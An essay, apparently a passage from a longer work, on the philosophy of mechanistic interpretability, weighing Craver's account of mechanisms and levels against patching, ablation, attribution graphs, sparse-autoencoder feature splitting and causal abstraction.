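Taken alone, the 2015 condition may be too permissive. Suppose B becomes active only after someone removes A. B and the rest of the network can then produce the behavior without A, so B seems to qualify. But B does nothing in an ordinary run, and Craver's components are things that parts actually do. Recording B's activity with A intact would show that B is inactive, which is a good reason to keep the top-down half of the test.

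### Compensation, and why patching and ablation disagree

*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Cody Rushing and Neel Nanda showing that when researchers ablate attention heads, later parts of the network can partly compensate, by an amount that varies from one input to the next. The measured effect of an ablation therefore depends on both what the part was doing and how the rest of the network responds.

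Ablation can also make a part seem necessary when it isn't. Hu and colleagues describe a region of the zebra finch's brain where brief silencing disrupts singing at once. If researchers destroy the region permanently, the bird sings badly for a while and then recovers. The sudden silencing apparently disturbs other circuits that can work without the region.

In July 2026 Khemais proved that patching and ablation can disagree even when no part compensates for another. The proof concerns an idealised network in which each part adds a contribution to a total, and the sign of the total determines the answer. Patching a part's activity from run 1 into run 2 changes the total by the difference between its contributions in the two runs. Ablating the part in run 2 removes only its contribution in that run. Either change can be large while the other is small.

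For example, a network could have two such parts. In run 1, each contributes 1, so the total is 2 and the answer is yes. In run 2, each contributes −½, so the total is −1 and the answer is no. Copying one part's activity from run 1 into run 2 changes the total to 1 − ½ = ½ and the answer to yes. Removing that part from run 2 instead leaves a total of −½, so the answer is still no. A researcher who only patches would conclude that either part can control the answer, while one who only ablates would conclude that neither matters.

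Real networks don't simply add up their parts' contributions, so the theorem shows that this pattern can occur but not how common it is. Khemais found the same pattern in a small transformer trained on an artificial task, where patching one site more than restored the answer but ablating that site left most answers correct.

Patching tests whether a part can bring about the behaviour, and ablation tests whether the behaviour needs the part. Craver and colleagues' first two conditions require a part to pass both tests, so duplicate parts fail because the behaviour doesn't need any one of them.

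### Relevance, role and organisation

Finding that a part matters still leaves a lot to explain. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that ablating a circuit shows how that ablation affects a chosen measure on the prompts tested, and does not show that the circuit is the one place where the mechanism is. Hu and colleagues separate three claims that are easy to run together:

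- Causal relevance means that changing the part changes the behaviour.
- Causal role is the particular operation that the part performs.
- Organisation is how the roles of different parts depend on one another.

They want researchers to establish a part's role by proposing what operation it performs, and then predicting which later activity an intervention will change and which it will leave unchanged. To establish organisation, researchers have to compare the results of several interventions.

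One example of organisation comes from mice preparing to move. An area on each side of the brain maintains a pattern of activity during a short delay before the movement. When researchers briefly silenced one side, its pattern soon recovered, but when they silenced both, the pattern had not recovered by the end of the delay. So each side can maintain the pattern alone and restore it in the other, which researchers could not have learned by silencing only one side. In the two-head network, removing both heads, A and B, shows that they matter jointly. To find out whether B is a duplicate or a backup, researchers would also have to record B before and after removing A.

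### Attribution graphs

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's attribution graphs, which are meant to show relevance, role and organisation together for a single prompt. The researchers train a stand-in for some of a language model's layers. It expresses those layers' activity as a combination of features, much as a sparse autoencoder does. The graph for a prompt shows which features were active and how much each contributed to later features and to the next word.

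Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). Given a prompt about the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model answers "Austin". The graph shows features for Texas on the path between Dallas and Austin. When the researchers replaced these with features for California, the model answered "Sacramento".

The swap is better evidence than an ablation by Hu and colleagues' standards. Removing the Texas features and getting a wrong answer would have shown only that the features are relevant. The swap tested the claim that their role is to signal to later parts of the model which state's capital to give, and this claim predicted the new answer. The arrows in the graph describe the mechanism's organisation.

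Graphs also have an advantage over single ablation when parts are redundant. A graph shows what each feature contributed on the actual run, so two features that each added 1 to a score would presumably both be counted as contributing.

The graphs, though, fall well short of the "all" in "all and only". Lindsey and colleagues report that the method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Each graph also contains error nodes, which represent activity that the features fail to reproduce. An error node can affect later features, but the graph doesn't explain where its activity came from. If error nodes contribute heavily to an answer, the graph is missing components, although a reader can at least see that something is missing.

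The graphs leave out part of the organisation because the method takes as given which positions each attention head attended to during the run, and traces only the information that the head passed on. In the circuit that continues "the cat sat on the mat. The cat" with "sat", a graph could show information about "sat" reaching the final position. It would not explain why the head selected "sat" from the earlier words, and that selection is most of what the circuit does.

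"Only" is harder to judge. The features belong to the stand-in, which might reach the model's result in a different way, and a stand-in trained differently might have different features. The researchers therefore check their graphs by intervening on the original model, as they did with Texas and California. Grant and colleagues cite 2025 work by Lindsey and colleagues for multiplying feature values by as much as 15 in such interventions. If a model never reaches such values on its own, the result shows what the features can do at that strength, but is weaker evidence of what they do in an ordinary run.

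## Whether a network has one correct set of parts and levels

Researchers can test a part for relevance only after they have picked it out, and they could have picked out different parts. Sparse autoencoders with different settings, for instance, give different lists of features for the same activations. Researchers and philosophers disagree about whether any list is the correct one.

### True features

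Many researchers write as if a trained network had one true set of parts. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) quotes Bereska and Gavves on the search for "the true, disentangled features" and Sharkey and colleagues on "carving neural networks at their joints", a metaphor from Plato.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, defend a view of this kind. They argue that a network that does well on new data must have learned real regularities during training. What it learned causes its behaviour, so the explanation of that behaviour is already inside the network, and researchers have to extract it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call the ideal version of this explanation the ur-explanation and say it is unique.

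An explanation must therefore match the network's intermediate steps as well as its answers. For each layer i, the explanation predicts activations sᵢ, and the network's actual activations are xᵢ. The explanation is faithful to the extent that sᵢ is close to xᵢ at every layer, over a chosen range of inputs. Long multiplication and repeated addition, for example, give the same products through different intermediate steps, so a faithful account of a network that used one would not fit a network that used the other.

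Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that researchers can find the ur-explanation. They adapt Putnam's argument that the success of scientific theories would be a miracle if the theories were far from the truth. Likewise, it would be a strange coincidence if a badly wrong explanation kept predicting a network's activations layer by layer.

This is a reasonable argument that a successful explanation is roughly right, but it doesn't show that only one explanation is. Suppose a layer has two neurons, with activations (3, 1). In one explanation, these activations are 3 units of a feature in the direction (1, 0) plus 1 unit of a feature in the direction (0, 1). In another, they are 2 units of (1, 1) plus 1 unit of (1, −1). Both add up to exactly (3, 1), so both are equally faithful to the layer under the definition of faithfulness.

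Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that the best explanation for people to use depends on what they already understand and want to do. Someone steering a model can manage with a rougher explanation than someone who has to guarantee its safety. Ayonrinde and Jaburi seem to think there is one explanation to extract and many useful approximations to it.

### Feature splitting

In 2023 Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic used a sparse autoencoder to rewrite the activity of 512 neurons in a small language model as combinations of more than 4,000 features. When there are more features than neurons, many different combinations can give the same activity, so accuracy alone doesn't determine which to use. The autoencoder is trained to use few features at a time. Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that anyone who uses an autoencoder assumes that features are rarely active and combine by simple addition.

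The network's activity is still relevant to which pair of directions we choose. If the two neurons above usually had activations like (3, 3) and (2, −2), the directions (1, 1) and (1, −1) would describe each case with one feature, while the other pair would need two. But this is a reason to choose the diagonal pair only if we already prefer descriptions with fewer active features.

Researchers also choose how many features the autoencoder may learn. When they allow more, a single feature often divides into several narrower ones. Researchers call this feature splitting. For example, a small autoencoder might have one feature for French text, while a larger one has separate features for French recipes and French contracts. Williams and colleagues say researchers lack a principled way to choose between the resulting lists of features. They think this looks like a failure only if one assumes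 there is one true list.

Williams and colleagues use Craver's levels to question the assumption that a network has one correct set of parts and levels. Researchers can treat a neuron's firing as a simple activity in one explanation and explain it by the opening and closing of ion channels in another. Neither level is more truly the mechanism. Williams and colleagues conclude that researchers should judge a division of a network by how well it supports understanding, prediction and intervention. The best division may depend on whether they want to control a model's outputs or detect deception.

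Nested levels don't support that conclusion very well. A nested hierarchy is a single division into parts, continued at several levels. A clock has gears and the gears have teeth, but a list of the gears and a list of the teeth aren't alternative ways to divide the clock.

Feature splitting also doesn't look like nesting by Craver's definition. When a model reads a French recipe, the small autoencoder's French feature and the larger one's French-recipe feature both become active. The opening of ion channels is a component in a neuron's firing, but the narrow feature's activity is not a component in the broad one's. The two features stand for a broader and a narrower category, like "dog" and "spaniel", and a spaniel is a kind of dog rather than a part of one. Ayonrinde and Jaburi similarly distinguish how general a feature's concept is from how features make up circuits.

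Training several autoencoders on the same activations from different random starting points would give better evidence. If they all learned the same features, that would suggest that the features belong to the network, though it could also reflect assumptions that all the autoencoders share. They might instead learn different features that span the same subspace, meaning that the same activations can be built from either set. The two pairs of directions in the example do this, since each pair spans the whole plane. The subspace would then be a better candidate for a component than any single feature in it.

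### The charge of reductionism

Williams and colleagues also use nested levels to answer Hendrycks and Hiscott, who call mechanistic interpretability reductionist. They reply that looking for mechanisms doesn't require treating lower levels as more important or more real than higher ones. Craver's account does support them here. By his definition, a circuit is as much a working part as the neurons in it, and an explanation that stops at circuits is still mechanistic.

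Craver does not reject all reduction. In *Levels*, Craver says that if reduction just means explaining a phenomenon by its organised parts, scientists can do it one phenomenon at a time, without deriving one whole science from another. In *Mechanisms and Emergence*, Craver (2015) adds that a whole mechanism can do nothing that its parts, organised and interacting, cannot do. A critic who thinks that large networks have abilities that no account of their parts could explain therefore disagrees with Craver, and the point about levels doesn't settle that disagreement.

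Other critics might say only that such an account would be too complicated to be useful. Craver concedes much of this. Thousands of researchers have worked on long-term potentiation for over forty years without fully explaining it, and people can't keep track of what follows from a single change in a mechanism with so many interacting parts. Craver attributes this difficulty to human limits, not to the mechanism. That is a reasonable philosophical position, but it is less reassuring in interpretability, where the goal is for people to understand the network.

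### Levels of description

David Marr's levels are often more useful for networks than levels of mechanism. Marr distinguished three questions about any machine that processes information:

- The computational level concerns what the machine computes and why that is the right thing to compute.
- The algorithmic level concerns how the machine represents its inputs and outputs, and the steps by which it turns one into the other.
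- The implementation level concerns the physical machinery that carries out those steps.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi apply these levels to networks. They place the multiplication of inputs by weights, and the chips that do it, at the implementation level, and say that researchers already know essentially everything formal about that level. A full record of the arithmetic for one input proves what the network outputs for that input, but it is far too long to be illuminating, so interpretability researchers mostly work at the other two levels.

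Craver distinguishes Marr's levels, which are different descriptions of one whole, from levels of mechanism, which relate a whole to its parts. Craver illustrates this with a procedure for subtraction. The machine computes a difference if the inputs are ordinary numbers, but a division if they are logarithms, because log(a/b) = log a − log b. What the procedure computes depends on its context, and the subtraction is not a part of the division.

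Researchers can test such descriptions with causal abstraction, a framework developed by Atticus Geiger and colleagues. Roughly, a simple description fits a network if changing a variable in the description has an effect that matches the effect of changing the corresponding activity in the network. Suppose a network adds three numbers. It might add the first two and then the third, or the last two and then the first. We can't tell which from its ordinary answers, because the totals are the same.

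An intervention can show which two numbers the network adds first. A researcher runs the network on 1, 2, 3 and then on 4, 5, 9, finds the activity that seems to carry the subtotal, and copies it from the second run into the first. If the subtotal is the sum of the first two numbers, 9 replaces 3 and the answer becomes 9 + 3 = 12. If it is the sum of the last two, 14 replaces 5 and the answer becomes 1 + 14 = 15.

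Williams and colleagues mention causal abstraction as a recent development that fits their pluralism, and it supports their view better than nested mechanisms do. "The network adds three numbers" and "the network adds the first two numbers, then the third" can both be true of the same run, and either may be the more useful description. But a description with the wrong subtotal fails the test for causal abstraction, however useful someone finds it.

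The same experiment can also reveal a component, since the activity that carries the subtotal is part of the process of adding. This makes the two senses of "level" easy to confuse. In *Defending Levels* (2022), Craver says that both senses are scientifically useful, but that people should be very careful about conflating them.

### Doing without levels

Some philosophers would rather drop the word "level." Eronen (2015) argues in *Levels of Organization* that scientists need only two ideas, composition (what is made of what) and scale (how big things are or how fast processes happen). *What's to Gain by Letting Go of Levels*, a 2022 talk, explores giving up the language of levels except in a few narrow uses.

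Eronen mainly criticizes the account of levels of mechanism that Craver and Bechtel defend, starting with the four levels in Craver's maze example. NMDA receptors in different kinds of neurons belong to different smaller mechanisms, so Eronen thinks Craver's definition gives a branching tree with many separate molecular levels rather than a single level that contains all the receptors. Eronen also doubts that neuroscientists rely on levels as much as Craver suggests. In a search of ten years of *The Journal of Neuroscience*, the phrase "cellular level" appeared in 572 of about 16,500 articles, or less than 3.5 percent. This is weak evidence, because an article can rely on the idea of a cellular level without using that phrase.

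Craver accepts the branching and says that the four levels follow a single strand of the tree, from one mechanism to one of its components and on down. He also accepts an odd result that the philosopher Lindley Darden pointed out to him. Suppose a mechanism has two components, A and B, and B has a component, C. A isn't part of B or C, and neither is part of A, so A is at the same level as both. But B and C are at different levels. Craver thinks this is harmless because being "at the same level" was never supposed to mean much.

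Craver resists abandoning levels. *Levels* compares the levels metaphor to metaphors of weight and spatial inclusion, which are too basic to how people think for anyone to seriously propose giving them up. *Defending Levels* calls the wish to eliminate levels "an over-reaction to a real problem", since people can avoid confusing different senses of "level" by saying each time what they are ranking and by what relation.

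The remaining disagreement is small. Eronen keeps parts and wholes, and Craver's levels are parts and wholes with an added condition of relevance. Craver can't give up this condition, because without it a car's mud-flaps would count as components of its accelerating. An interpretability researcher could write "this head is a component in continuing the sequence" without mentioning levels. The description would lose nothing, and readers would be less likely to think of the network's layers.

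### What the researcher decides

Craver's account allows more than one correct set of parts, but for a different reason from the one Williams and colleagues give. On his account, a part counts as a component only relative to a particular phenomenon. Craver imagines asking two scientists for the relevant parts of a nerve cell. Camillo Golgi, who stained cells to see their shapes, would list the cell's large structures. Hodgkin, who studied the nerve impulse, would list membranes, ion flows and voltage differences. Both lists can be correct because each scientist is answering a different question.

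Similarly, the parts of a language model that matter when it names a state capital may differ from those that matter when it answers in French. Researchers choose which of these phenomena to explain according to their aims. Once they have chosen, though, Craver holds that the relevant parts are a matter of fact, whatever the researchers would find convenient.

Not every disagreement between autoencoders is acceptable under this kind of pluralism. An autoencoder isn't trained to explain a particular behaviour of the model, so giving it more features doesn't select a different phenomenon. If two lists of features lead to conflicting accounts of why the model answered "Austin", at least one account is wrong about something, though both may be acceptable if they differ only in detail.

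However, Craver leaves more to the researcher than this suggests. In *Mechanisms and Emergence*, Craver says that people might "equally correctly" draw a mechanism's boundaries in any number of ways, so there is no uniquely correct number of levels. The choice depends partly on their instruments, background theories and even human psychology. *Mechanisms and natural kinds* (2009) likewise says that deciding where one mechanism ends and another begins unavoidably involves convention.

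One reason is that the parts of most systems are only partly independent. For example, on a scale from 0 to 1, the strength of influence between three groups of neurons might be 0.9 between A and B, 0.4 between B and C, and 0.1 between A and C. A researcher who groups together whatever is linked by more than 0.5 will count A and B as one part and C as another. A researcher who agrees with all these measurements but uses a cut-off of 0.3 will count all three as a single part. So relevance may be a matter of fact, but the number of parts and levels depends partly on the cut-off researchers choose.

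*Mechanistic Hierarchy Realism and Function Perspectivalism* argues that Craver can't treat levels as simply there in the world, because he holds that functions depend on perspective. The heart pumps, makes a noise and gives off heat, and on his view pumping counts as its function only because of what we want to explain. But we need to know a thing's function before we can divide it into working parts. A clock used as a doorstop has different relevant parts from a clock used to tell the time. The article concludes that if functions depend on perspective, levels must too.

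The article's main example comes from the brain. When one neuron signals to another across a synapse, the two interact as equals, so the article puts them at the same level. But neurons firing together also create an electric field, which can alter the firing of a single neuron nearby. The article puts the field and the affected neuron at one level, and the neurons that create the field one level below. If the receiving neuron at the synapse helps create a field that affects the sending neuron, the two neurons are at the same level in the explanation of the synaptic signal and at different levels in the explanation of the field's effect.

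Craver has a good reply to the example, although he doesn't make it himself. The two explanations concern different phenomena, and he defines levels relative to a phenomenon. It also isn't clear that the neurons change places. The receiving neuron is a component in creating the field but not in the sending neuron's firing, so on Craver's definition it isn't below the sending neuron. This is Darden's odd result again, with the sending neuron as A, the field as B and the receiving neuron as C. The conflict in the article depends on the assumption that everything in a mechanism belongs to a definite layer, which Craver denies.

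The more general argument is harder to dismiss, since somebody has to choose what to explain. Some philosophers try to remove that choice by tying a thing's function to the process that selected it, which can include learning as well as evolution. This looks promising for trained networks, because training presumably kept InceptionV1's curve neurons for helping it to classify photographs. Detecting curves would then be their function, whatever a researcher wanted to know. But two networks with identical weights, one trained and one set by hand, could then have different functions while doing exactly the same thing on every input. This is a problem for anyone who explains behaviour by a system's current organisation.

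Interpretability also probably doesn't need functions of this sort. CLIP can misclassify an apple because of a paper label, although nothing in its training is likely to have favoured this mistake. Researchers can be right or wrong about which neurons are relevant to the mistake without deciding what any of those neurons are for.
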